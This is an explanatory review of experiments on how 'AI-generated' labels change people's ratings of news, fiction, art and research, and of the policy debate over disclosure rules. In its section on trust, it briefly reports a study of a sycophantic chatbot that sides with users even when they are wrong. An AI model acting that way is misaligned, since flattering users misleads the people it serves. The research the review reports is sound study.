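# How "AI-generated" labels change the judgments of people and of AI models

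## What an AI label is and how its effect is measured

An AI label is a notice to readers or viewers that artificial intelligence made a work or helped make it. Giving this notice is called disclosure. Researchers have run many experiments on whether the label changes how people judge the same work.

The basic method is to change the label while keeping the content the same. In the experiments in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers judged identical medical advice under one of three author labels: "human", "AI" or "human + AI". In the first experiment, with 1,050 readers, advice labelled "human" scored higher for empathy and reliability than the same advice labelled "AI". Both gaps were a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely ratings spread. The label had no detectable effect on how easy readers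 found the advice to understand.

The label effect is the change in a rating that the label alone causes when the work is identical. A label penalty is a label effect that lowers the rating of work labelled as AI-made.

An AI label is meant for people to see, whereas a machine-readable mark, such as a watermark or a signed record attached to a file, can be detected by software but is usually invisible to readers. The EU's AI Act now requires both in many cases. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output for machines, and those who use it to publish deepfakes, or text that informs the public on matters of public interest, must label that content visibly. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary guide to these rules, has a section for each group. The duties began on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for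 systems already on the market.

Labels differ in how much of the work they credit to AI. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) treat AI involvement as a spectrum in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*. They call a text AI-generated when a person supplies little more than a topic and the model writes the rest, and AI-altered when a person writes a draft and the model polishes the language. The EU's optional icons similarly distinguish fully generated from partly modified content, according to *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* by the digital-policy project CADE.

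It is unclear whether readers distinguish between "human + AI" and "AI" labels when they rate something. In the medical experiment, advice labelled "human + AI" scored about as low on empathy and reliability as advice labelled "AI". But people do distinguish between the labels when asked to compare. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how source labels affect judgments of fallacious comments, ranked "human" highest, followed by "human + AI", "AI + human", "AI", and finally comments with no disclosure.

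An AI label in the strict sense only gives notice of AI origin, without adding a warning. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put banners above a chat window. One read "This chatbot is AI, not human", and longer ones warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. The longer banners lowered trust in the chatbot, but the plain notice had no detectable effect.

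### Trust, quality and persuasion

Experimenters ask raters about quite different things, and people often quote the results as if they were one.

Trust, or credibility, is whether the reader believes the work or its author. Joos and colleagues asked raters how much they agreed that a post's author knew the topic, thought about the impact on readers and seemed honest. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, used separate scales for a fictitious author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability. A low score on these scales doesn't necessarily mean that readers doubted the text.

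Perceived quality is how well the work seems to do its job. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, showed raters pairs of texts and asked which paragraph was more readable, or which summary gave the most relevant information clearly. For persuasive writing, they asked which paragraph supported the argument more. This last question measures perceived quality rather than persuasion, because a reader can find an argument strong without changing their opinion.

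Researchers measure persuasion as the change in a reader's own view. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message in favour of it, and rate their support again. The average effect of the messages was to raise support by 9.74 points. A label's effect on persuasion is the difference between the shift under that label and the shift under another.

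An AI label can lower readers' trust in an article without measurably changing their opinion of the policy it discusses. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) gave 3,861 British adults a news-style article about universal basic income, and half of them saw a line at the end attributing the article to ChatGPT. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale. Support for the policy fell by 0.022, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero in a sample of that size.

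### Label effects and source effects

Suppose raters score texts from 1 to 10. A person wrote some of the texts and an AI model wrote the others. The experimenter puts each label on each kind of text to separate the label from the work itself.

| | Labelled "human" | Labelled "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| AI text | 6.2 | 5.8 |

Each row shows the same text under different labels. The rating drops from 6.0 to 5.6 for the human text and from 6.2 to 5.8 for the AI text, so the label effect is -0.4. The label is the same within each column, and the AI text scores 0.2 higher than the human text in both columns. This +0.2 is the source effect, the difference in ratings caused by who or what actually made the work, with the label held constant.

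If the experimenter had used only correct labels, the experiment would have just two of the four cells, 6.0 and 5.8, and the finding would be that people rate AI text 0.2 lower. That is accurate, but the difference is the sum of a label effect of -0.4 and a source effect of +0.2, which can't be separated using those two ratings alone. If the AI text were somewhat better, the two effects would cancel. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which something like this happened. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but believing that AI had written them lowered that feeling, so AI and human replies came out equal under accurate labels.

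The table is simpler than real results, where the label effect could easily be larger for one kind of text than for the other. No single number would then describe it. The table also has no column for unlabelled work, so the -0.4 could mean that the AI label subtracts 0.4, that the human label adds 0.4, or that each accounts for part of the difference.

In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) showed AI-generated and real faces with no label, with "Made with AI" and with "Made by a human". They point out that a study which changes only the labels on one set of pictures cannot detect an effect of whether the pictures were actually AI-generated. Joos and colleagues instead changed the text and showed no labels. Their 214 participants rated AI-altered LinkedIn posts about as trustworthy as the human originals and could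 not reliably tell them apart.

### Who sees which label

An anecdote can't show a label's effect without a comparison group. In May 2026 the artist SHL0MS posted part of a real Monet on X with the platform's "Made with AI" label, and asked people to explain why it was inferior to a real Monet. Lichtenberg (2026), in *6.7 million people thought they were ripping apart an AI-generated Monet painting*, quotes replies that confidently criticised the composition and colours. But nobody saw the same picture without the label, and the caption had asked for faults, so some of those critics might have disliked the picture anyway.

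Haverals and Martin (2025) make a proper comparison in *The human-authorship halo*. They took thirty passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one anecdote in ninety-nine styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then they asked 556 people which of two passages better matched the style. In the blind condition, where the passages were labeled only "A" and "B", people chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time. They chose it 47.8% of the time in the true-label condition and 61.5% of the time in the swapped-label condition, where each passage carried the other author's name.

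Haverals and Martin measure bias as the gap between swapped and true labels, which was 13.7 percentage points. Because the two labels in a pair trade places, the gap combines the favorable effect of the human label with the unfavorable effect of the AI label. Queneau's fame may also account for part of it. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plain wording "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and got a similar pattern from AI raters (language models that do the judging), but they did not run this check on people.

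Raters in a blind condition may still have a view about who wrote a text. Haverals and Martin kept any mention of AI from their blind group, whereas Zhu and colleagues asked theirs to guess which text was human before choosing a favourite. People also guess without being asked. Among readers whom Gallegos and colleagues gave no label, 39% thought a human had written the message and 31% thought AI had. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that people tend to credit the artworks they like to human artists. They may think a human made a work because they like it, or like it because they think a human made it, and only an experiment that manipulates one of these can settle which.

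Experimenters also have to choose between different raters for each condition and the same raters throughout. Haverals and Martin used different people, because someone who sees several labelling conditions may work out what the study is about. Nakano and colleagues had the same 261 Japanese participants rate an author, told them that some percentage of the text came from AI, and had them rate the author again. (GPT-4o had written all the texts, and the percentages were made up.) Comparing each person's two ratings removes differences between generous and harsh raters. But asking the same questions again right after the disclosure tends to invite people to change their answers. This design also measures the reaction to finding out late, which might be harsher than the reaction to a label shown from the start.

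The effect of a label can also depend on the surrounding items. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (Mitrevska and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2019 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read human-written Airbnb host profiles under AI or human labels. By its account, the AI label lowered trust only when readers believed they were looking at a mix of AI-written and human-written profiles. When every profile was labelled as AI, trust was similar to when every profile was labelled as human. An experiment that shows each person one labelled item can therefore miss an effect that appears in a mixed feed. Mixing may also make unlabelled items seem more genuine by contrast (the implied authenticity effect).

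A label can only work on people who notice and believe it. *Label Over Logic?* reports that some participants suspected AI behind comments labelled "human" because the prose was too polished, while others took typos in "AI" comments as a sign of a person. Gallegos and colleagues found that 94.6% of people who saw the AI label believed it, compared with 89.3% of those who saw the (false) human label. Excluding the disbelievers widened the gap in persuasion between the two labels from 1.04 points to 1.82, just short of statistical significance. But this removed 74 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group, so the groups were no longer purely the product of random assignment. Wang and colleagues asked four questions after the article but none about the label, so their estimate averages over everyone, including any readers who stopped before the last line and missed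 the label.

### How large, and how sure

When the outcome is a choice between two texts, researchers usually report percentage points. In Zhu and colleagues' rephrasing task, raters chose the human paragraph 48.8% of the time in blind comparisons and 64.8% of the time with correct labels, a rise of 16 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues report this as a 32.9% increase, which is relative to the blind rate. Both figures are correct, but comparing the 32.9% with another study's percentage points would make the effect look about twice as large as it is.

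Ratings need a different measure, since 0.4 of a point is a lot on a five-point scale and very little on a hundred-point one. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the ratings. If the standard deviation in the invented example is 1.6, then

d = (5.6 - 6.0) / 1.6 = -0.25.

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of -0.25 means that a random rating given under the "human" label will be higher than a random rating given under the "AI" label about 57 times in 100. Because d depends on how much raters disagree, the same drop of 0.4 would give a d of -0.5 if the standard deviation were 0.8.

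Many of the disputes about AI labels depend on null results, which are easy to mistake for evidence of no effect. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than one time in twenty. If the true effect is the -0.25 above and 50 people rate the text under each label, only about one experiment in four would reach significance. The rest would report "no significant difference" even though the effect exists. Detecting it four times in five takes roughly 250 people per label.

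The confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, is more informative than the verdict on statistical significance. Gallegos and colleagues found a difference in persuasion of -1.04 points between the AI label and the human label, with a 95% interval from -2.89 to 0.80. That range includes zero, but it also includes a label that removes nearly three of the roughly ten points by which the messages moved people. They acknowledge that they may have missed a small effect, and argue that one so small would be a weak reason for a labelling law.

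A non-significant result is not enough to show that a label has no meaningful effect. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that an effect smaller than d = 0.15 would not matter, and recruited 700 people per banner to detect an effect of 0.15. They would conclude that a banner had no meaningful effect on users only if the interval stopped short of 0.15 in the helpful direction. Their participants had discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. The plain AI notice met this criterion for willingness to repair the conflict (d = 0.03, interval -0.08 to 0.14). The warning that the chatbot may agree with users even when they are wrong did not meet it for participants' belief that they were in the right (d = -0.08, interval -0.19 to 0.03). The warning's effect on that belief is not significant, but the data are compatible with a helpful effect as large as 0.19, so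 the result shows neither an effect nor the lack of a meaningful one.

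## Four views of what AI labels do

Most arguments about AI labels draw on one of four views. Lawmakers tend to say that labels inform people and protect them from deception. Many researchers who study workplaces, newsrooms and journals think people are judged more harshly when they disclose their use of AI, and so learn to hide it. Others find that labels change little. Some philosophers think it is reasonable to rate work lower after learning that AI wrote it, because authorship is evidence about the work. These views often concern different cases, so a senator worried about a fake photo of an explosion and a journal editor with too many manuscripts could both be right about labels.

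### Labels inform and protect

Supporters of labelling laws make claims about both rights and consequences. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's executive vice-president for technology, said in the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) that "Europeans have a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read. US senators used similar words in June 2026 when they introduced the AI Labeling Act, which would require both visible and machine-readable disclosures on AI-generated content. Brian Schatz, one of the sponsors, said in the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Schatz, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Provide More Transparency* (2026) that "people deserve to know" whether what they see online is real.

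The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that transparency should reduce impersonation, fraud, misinformation and manipulation at scale, and help people make informed decisions. *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, the Commission's web page introducing the document, adds that people will be able to "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI". That goal is demanding, because a label that lowered trust in everything AI made, accurate or not, would not meet it.

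Experiments could show that the claim about consequences is false, but the rights claim doesn't depend on their results. Someone may be entitled to know that a voice on the phone is synthetic even if knowing makes no difference to what they do.

In *Something AI Should Tell You*, the philosopher Sarah Fisher (2024) argues for labels on the grounds that synthetic content is often more likely to be inaccurate than other content, and more convincing when it is. People have learned to trust photographs because a camera responds mechanically to light, and to be more wary of drawings. AI images look like photographs but can depart from reality as freely as drawings. Fisher thinks this argument is weaker for text, since no writing technology ever worked like a camera and developers have reasons to make chatbots accurate. But language models also make different mistakes from people. A human bullshitter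 usually has a motive, such as wanting to impress, that readers can watch for. A model that invents a citation has no such motive, so readers need other checks, and a label helps them know when to use them.

Few readers know what the other checks are, but Fisher expects people to learn them, much as they learned to judge other people without a theory of the mind. Labels could also limit people's doubt to labelled content. If people react to fakes by doubting everything, they lose true beliefs too, and liars can dismiss real recordings as fake. Fisher admits that labels could mislead people who trust the labelling system too much and so believe unlabelled fakes.

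In science, the debate is mostly about sources. *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* includes the argument that an author's promise to take responsibility is not enough, because no author can fully verify that a model's text is properly sourced, so "readers deserve to be warned". To avoid stigmatising non-native speakers, the warning should specify whether authors used the model to generate text or to clean up their own.

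### Labels punish honesty

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, report across 13 experiments that disclosing AI use lowers trust, although openness usually raises it. They think people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, so disclosure makes the work look less legitimate. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* divides this loss of legitimacy into doubts about whether the work is typical, committed and authentic.

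News organisations have long assumed that openness about their methods builds trust, but Toff and Simon suggest in *Or they could just not use it?* that readers who know little about how a newsroom uses AI will treat the label as a warning. Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Transparency Dilemma* that a label can make news less credible, but that leaving it off can make readers feel manipulated.

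The view also holds that people respond to the penalty by hiding their use of AI. BaHammam (2025), in *The Transparency Paradox*, calls under-disclosure a possible "strategic adaptation to biased evaluation systems". If researchers who use AI well keep quiet, their colleagues never see good examples, and the stigma that made them keep quiet survives. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) adds that the temptation grows with the importance of the work, because a permanent disclosure matters little for a minor note but a lot for a career-defining paper. Authors can also under-disclose without lying, by stretching a phrase like "minimal editorial support" or discounting the help they got early on.

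Whether an author does better to hide AI use depends on the chance of getting caught. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell furthest when someone else exposed the AI use. Suppose that an author loses 2 units of trust by disclosing AI use and 5 by being exposed. An author who cares only about trust does better to stay silent if the chance of exposure is below 2/5, or 40%. Schilke and Reimann suggest that strict enforcement, for instance with AI detectors, could make disclosure the better choice. But Avi Staiman, who runs an editing company for academics, calls such detectors "notoriously unreliable" in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026), and reports a surge in clients who want signs of AI removed from their texts.

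The best-known evidence that researchers hide their AI use comes from He and Bu (2025). *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* found explicit disclosures in only 76 of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 (0.1%), although 70% of journals had AI policies. Because that total includes papers whose authors never used AI, a fairer figure is the one He and Bu gave in Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed*, which is one disclosure for every 40 papers with statistical signs of AI use. That rate is still very low, but it doesn't show why authors didn't disclose. Staiman names fear as the main reason, and also mentions unclear rules, the extra work, weak enforcement and authors who don't realise that their software uses AI.

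In computer science, by contrast, *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found disclosure statements in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and in 40% of those at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Neither conference strictly enforced disclosure, so fear of a penalty doesn't stop everyone from disclosing. Some of these statements may give readers very little information, though, since 95 ICLR submissions carried an identical one.

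Most people who hold this view want better disclosure rules rather than none. BaHammam proposes four levels of disclosure, from none for grammar correction to full documentation when AI produced the central ideas. Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, would let authors decide whether to disclose AI use when it only helped with the writing. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* argues that requiring authors to submit every prompt would lead some honest researchers to disclose nothing, and that policies should take into account how researchers are likely to behave.

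### Labels change little

A label might change little because readers overlook it, or because they notice it and respond to the content anyway. A bigger label might fix the first problem but would not fix the second.

The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues points to the second, since nearly everyone believed the AI label but it made no significant difference to persuasion. *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), a policy brief on that experiment from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), suggests that such a result could hide opposite reactions that cancel out in the average, with some readers trusting AI less and others crediting it with expertise.

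A different version of this view is that people give up nothing by rating a text low. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, found that people rated a short story lower under an AI label but would spend as much time and money to finish it. If that holds generally, label penalties in surveys reflect what people think they should say more than what they choose to read.

Few researchers claim that labels never matter. The policy brief says that labels may make content more transparent but may not be enough on their own. It also recommends media literacy education and limits on how widely platforms spread AI-generated content. Morosoli and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment that found no effect of AI labels on the credibility of news, but note that more recent studies tend to find negative effects.

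### A lower rating is reasonable

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doesn't want to receive AI-written emails about philosophy and thinks journals should reject AI-written articles. His argument, which Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes at length, is about "evidence about evidence". An article presents reasons for a claim. If an expert wrote it, that is a further reason to think those reasons deserve attention, even if a model could have produced exactly the same words.

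Critics reply that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. Schwitzgebel agrees, but points out that it is also sound whether it appears in a top journal or on an obscure blog, and readers still sensibly consider where it was published because they have limited time and often can't check the details. On this view, it also isn't enough for an expert to approve a model's draft, because people reading a finished text accept approximate words that they would never have chosen themselves.

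All of this depends on the premise that human experts "think differently and better than LLMs" (large language models). A commenter on Daily Nous questions both parts of that premise. Better models could also make it false, one field at a time. In a field where a model is the better judge, the same reasoning would make an AI label a reason to keep reading.

Fisher also gives reasons for discounting AI-made work that don't depend on the AI's ability. If we learned that AI had made Picasso's *Guernica*, we would probably value it less, because we value art partly as the product of a person's mind. If bots were behind a campaign to change the voting system, we could discount it, because bots don't get a vote. These arguments justify rating a work's meaning lower or giving it less weight as an opinion, but they don't justify rating a paragraph as less readable because AI wrote it.

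Effort is harder to judge from a label, because AI use doesn't tell you how much work someone did. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* contrasts an essay that a student had ChatGPT write and submitted unchanged with a paper whose author used Claude to put hard-won ideas into fluent English. Putting the same label on both would mislead readers about how much work went into one of them.

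The bioethicist and journal editor Udo Schuklenk rejects most of this, at least for journals. In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026), he argues that reviewers should judge the work and ignore where it came from, as they already do when journals hide authors' names. He argues that a journal needs a guarantor, a named person who vouches for the claims and faces consequences if they are false. Schuklenk and Schwitzgebel agree that an argument's soundness doesn't depend on its author, but they disagree about whether it matters who composed the sentences once someone has vouched for them.

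### Where the views fit together

Several of these claims can be true at once. A label can inform readers without changing their opinion, which would satisfy the right to know and fit the findings of Gallegos and colleagues. It can lower trust in an author but leave the argument just as persuasive. It can also be reasonable for each reader to trust an author less for using AI, while authors still have a reason to hide that use, because they lose the same amount of trust whether or not the loss is reasonable.

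EU law already combines protection with accountability. The European Commission's *Recital 134*, part of the preamble to the AI Act, exempts AI-generated text on matters of public interest from labelling if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. Whoever holds that responsibility is close to Schuklenk's guarantor. The exemption is hard to reconcile with a general right to know, which would still apply after an editor approved the text.

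*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) uses a formal model of a platform and its creators to show when disclosure rules protect more than they punish. If AI content is poor, a disclosure rule mainly discourages people from using AI and doesn't improve what they post. If AI content is very good, the loss of credibility and the cost of enforcement push creators away from a useful tool. Disclosure helps when the quality is between these extremes, where it preserves trust without much loss of efficiency.

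### Where they part

The disagreements come down to eight questions.

1. Do labels lower ratings of the same work? If large experiments kept finding no difference, there would be no punishment for honesty and no lower rating for Schwitzgebel to defend. A consistent drop would count against the view that labels change little. The answer may depend on the scale, since Toff and Simon found lower trust in labelled news but no lower ratings of its accuracy or fairness.

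2. Do labels make messages less persuasive? The Commission wants transparency to reduce manipulation. If people believe the label and the message moves them just as far, that hope is in trouble. A large fall in persuasion would be equally awkward for those who say labels change little.

3. Do labels help people tell true from false? The protective view would come off badly if labels lowered belief in true and false items equally, and worse if they made unlabelled falsehoods more believable.

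4. Do AI raters respond to labels as people do? *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found no evidence of a penalty for AI assistance, and some for work credited to AI agents or AI authors. A penalty here would be hard to defend on Schwitzgebel's grounds, because an AI rater isn't short of time to read the paper. If there is none, authors have less to fear from disclosure as AI does more of the reviewing.

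5. Is a lower rating a bias or a reasonable inference? A reasonable penalty should shrink when readers get better evidence about the work. One that stayed the same size would look like prejudice. Toff and Simon found that a list of sources largely offset the loss of trust, which favours the reasonable reading.

6. What does disclosure cost the person who discloses? If people who disclose end up no worse off than those who stay silent, the claim that labels teach people to hide loses its motive.

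7. What can watermarks and content credentials show? Labels protect people only if they reach deceptive content. If deceivers can easily strip the marks or use tools that never add them, the rules mostly bind honest people, and the Commission's case weakens. Marks that survived would make hiding much harder.

8. Would provenance rules reduce the bias or make it worse? Schilke and Reimann leave open whether the penalty will fade as AI use becomes normal. If it does, punishment for honesty was a passing problem. If it persists when nearly everything carries a label, Schwitzgebel's side would have to explain what readers are still learning from it.

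## Do labels lower ratings of the same work?

Labels usually lower ratings of news and other factual writing, though the drop is small. Results for fiction, art and advertising are less consistent, and some experiments find no reliable drop. Much of the variation seems to come from what people think the label means and whether they notice it.

### News and factual writing

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and the UK. In 2023 they showed Americans 16 headlines in the format of Facebook posts, half of them true and half false. For each story, people saw either the original headline or one that ChatGPT wrote from the full article. Some people saw no labels. Others saw "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on all the AI headlines, on half of them, or on a mixture of AI and human headlines.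 Another group saw no AI labels, but every false headline was labeled false.

The AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of AI headlines by 0.21 points on a six-point scale (95% interval 0.08 to 0.33). Willingness to share them fell by 0.12, which isn't statistically significant, but average willingness to share was only 2.29 out of 6, so it had little room to fall. The label lowered ratings of human headlines that wrongly carried it about as much as ratings of AI headlines, and the drop was about the same for true and false headlines.

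A "false" label lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.56 points across accuracy and sharing, while the AI label lowered ratings of AI headlines by 0.17, so readers evidently don't treat "AI-generated" as another word for "false". Without any labels, people rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the originals. That advantage is almost the same size as the drop caused by the AI label, so the two would roughly cancel in a feed with correct labels.

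Altay and Gilardi recruited through Prolific, where people sign up to take surveys for pay. Wang and colleagues used a panel that the polling firm Verian builds by sampling British postal addresses at random, so the accuracy penalty they found is a better guide to the general public, at least for one article about universal basic income. Interest in learning more about the policy also fell, by 0.096 on a four-point scale. Concern about misinformation in online news and support for the policy didn't change. Wang and colleagues suggest that interest is an immediate reaction to an article, whereas support rests on political views that one label is unlikely to shift. The penalty was about the same for the balanced and one-sided versions of the article, although they had expected a larger one for the one-sided version.

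Toff and Simon's study is the main exception on accuracy. They gave 1,483 Americans one of three articles generated by an AI start-up's system, on the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries, or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. Trust in the fictional news outlet averaged 5.9 out of 10 without the label and 5.5 with it. Accuracy ratings barely moved, from 2.06 to 2.03 on a four-point scale. With about 740 people in each group, an accuracy drop much larger than 3% of the scale is unlikely. Readers may have held the label against the outlet, about which they knew nothing else, and judged the article on its contents. But Wang and colleagues' readers also had a full article to judge, and they still rated it lower when it was labeled.

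The percentages these researchers publish aren't quite comparable. Altay and Gilardi divide the drop by the number of points on the scale (0.56 / 6 = 9.3%), whereas Wang and colleagues divide it by the distance between the scale's lowest and highest points (0.163 / 4 = 4.1%). The table uses the second method throughout.

| Experiment | What people rated | Drop under the AI label | Drop as a share of the scale |
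|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi, 2023 | Accuracy of AI headlines | 0.21 (scale 1 to 6) | 4.2% |
| Altay and Gilardi, 2024 | Accuracy of AI headlines | 0.12 (scale 1 to 6) | 2.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Accuracy of an article | 0.163 (five points) | 4.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Interest in the policy | 0.096 (four points) | 3.2% |
| Toff and Simon | Trust in the outlet | 0.4 (scale 0 to 10) | 4% |
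| Toff and Simon | Accuracy of an article | 0.03 (four points), not significant | 1% |

Most of the drops are between 2% and 4% of the scale. A drop of 0.21 on a six-point scale would result if about one in five readers rated a headline one point lower and the rest did not change their ratings.

Reviews that pool many news experiments have found that the penalty for an AI label is small. Kim, Lee and Park combined 41 effects from 31 studies and found that news with an AI label had a small but significant disadvantage over news with a human label, in the credibility of both the message and its source. Wang and Huang, in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, reviewed 30 experiments and found a small drop in credibility but no overall drop in other evaluations of the news.

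Kim and colleagues also found that the label lowered ratings more when a person had written the article. Altay and Gilardi found no such difference when they tested human-written and AI-generated headlines in one experiment. Their comparison is cleaner because separate studies also differ in topic, date and wording.

### What readers take "AI-generated" to mean

Altay and Gilardi's 2024 experiment, with 3,003 people, tested why the label lowers ratings. Some saw labelled headlines with no explanation. Others first read a weak, medium or strong definition of "AI-generated". In the weak definition, a journalist chose the topic and wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style. In the medium definition, AI wrote a first draft from sources that a journalist provided. In the strong definition, AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article.

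Compared with unlabelled AI headlines, the label without a definition lowered ratings of accuracy and sharing by 0.10 points, and the label with the strong definition lowered them by 0.08. The drop was not statistically significant with the weak and medium definitions. Altay and Gilardi conclude that readers assume full automation unless told otherwise. Consistent with this, people who had read no definition agreed most that the label usually means "AI wrote the whole article" (5.11 out of 7) and least that it means "AI selected the topic" (3.29).

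The weak and medium definitions limit the role of AI, but they also mention a journalist, which might reassure readers whatever they had assumed before. The strong definition combines choosing the topic with writing the article, so the experiment can't show which of these bothers people, although their answers suggest it's the writing.

Toff and Simon adapted their label from text on the start-up's website, which advertises a "fully autonomous" system. Their result is therefore best read as a penalty for full automation, and it may have little bearing on a newspaper whose reporters use AI to tidy their sentences.

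The wording of a label can by itself convey how much AI was involved. In an experiment summarised in Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*, Patrick Merle, Mitch Krueger and Erika Schneider showed 415 Americans a short fashion story labelled "AI-influenced", "AI-assisted" or "AI-generated". The story appeared either as a Reuters report or as a post on a marketing company's blog, and a footnote explained what the labels meant. On average, participants rated the story's credibility 5.03 out of 7 under "influenced", 4.41 under "assisted" and 3.85 under "generated".

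The gap of 1.18 points between "influenced" and "generated" is about 20% of the scale, several times larger than any drop in the table. It may be so large partly because one of the three credibility items asked whether the story was authentic, which an AI label bears on directly. The researchers also excluded 53 people who couldn't recall which label they had seen, so the averages describe attentive readers. Because nobody saw the story without a label, the study can't show whether "AI-influenced" lowers credibility at all. The story's credibility depended on the label but the source's hardly did, which is the reverse of what Toff and Simon found. One label may not be enough to damage Reuters's reputation, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the blog's credibility didn't clearly suffer either.

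Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* offers little support for the idea that trust falls further when AI does more of the work. The organisation, which helps newsrooms earn public confidence, ran two controlled tests with Toff. Telling readers that AI had transcribed interviews or analysed documents lowered trust in the outlet by a small but statistically significant amount. Telling them that AI had drafted or summarised the story also lowered trust, but not significantly. Disclosing AI translation made virtually no difference. These results don't prove that disclosing transcription lowers trust more than disclosing drafting, because the drops were all small and the researchers ran the summary and translation tests separately, with real news brands.

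The same project tested longer and shorter disclosures. Confidence in the outlet rose as the label added how the newsroom had used AI, that a person had reviewed the result, and why the newsroom had used AI. But people were most confident when there was no label, or when the label stated that the newsroom had used no AI. An explanation therefore seems to restore some of the lost confidence, but not all of it.

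Research on advertising has found similar results. Kerim, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Transparency*, found that people liked ads less and thought them less authentic when the disclosure's wording suggested more automation. According to *More Than Saying “It's AI”*, people who find the disclosure of AI's role more transparent also find the way the ad was made more credible, which improves their attitude to the ad. This benefit was larger when the ad carried a sign that the company was complying with regulation.

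### Fiction, art and advertising

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) tested author labels on two summer stories of about 200 words, both written by Claude. Each reader saw one story, credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", credited to Claude, or with no author line. Readers rated the story's creativity and originality, how much they enjoyed it, and how likely they were to recommend it. The four ratings averaged 4.72 out of 7 under the human name, 4.52 under Claude's and 4.37 with no author line. None of these differences was statistically significant, and a simple penalty for AI doesn't easily explain why stories with no author line scored lowest.

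But this doesn't rule out a penalty for fiction. With 83 readers under the AI label and 77 under the human one, the 95% interval around the gap of 0.20 runs from a penalty of about 0.64 points to a bonus of about 0.24. The gap is 3.3% of the scale, about what the news experiments found. Detecting an effect of that size four times in five would take about 800 readers per label, ten times as many as Todasco and Cesare had. They acknowledge that their experiment could detect only medium effects, and that the true effect might be a small penalty, zero, or a slight benefit.

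The label did change how much work readers thought had gone into the story. Todasco and Cesare asked them how long the author had spent writing and refining it. The average estimate was 148 minutes under the human name, 75 minutes with no author named and 6 minutes under Claude's name. These are geometric means, which keep a few guesses of weeks from dominating the average. People often use effort as a clue to quality, which psychologists call the effort heuristic. Readers who imagined more work tended to enjoy the story more, including those who knew the author was an AI (a correlation of 0.37 in that group).

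The AI label didn't lower enjoyment, even though it sharply reduced the effort readers imagined and imagined effort goes with enjoyment. Todasco and Cesare's exploratory analysis splits the label's effect into a part that runs through imagined effort and a remainder. For one of the stories, *The Endless Summer*, imagined effort accounted for a loss of about one point of enjoyment compared with the human label, and the remainder for a gain of about 1.1 points. Perhaps readers are impressed by a decent story that took six minutes. It seems at least as likely that causation runs partly the other way, and people who enjoyed a story guessed that it took longer to write. In that case, imagined effort affects enjoyment less than the analysis implies, and there is no large separate gain to explain. An experiment could settle this by keeping the AI label constant and telling some readers that the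 author had spent days on revisions.

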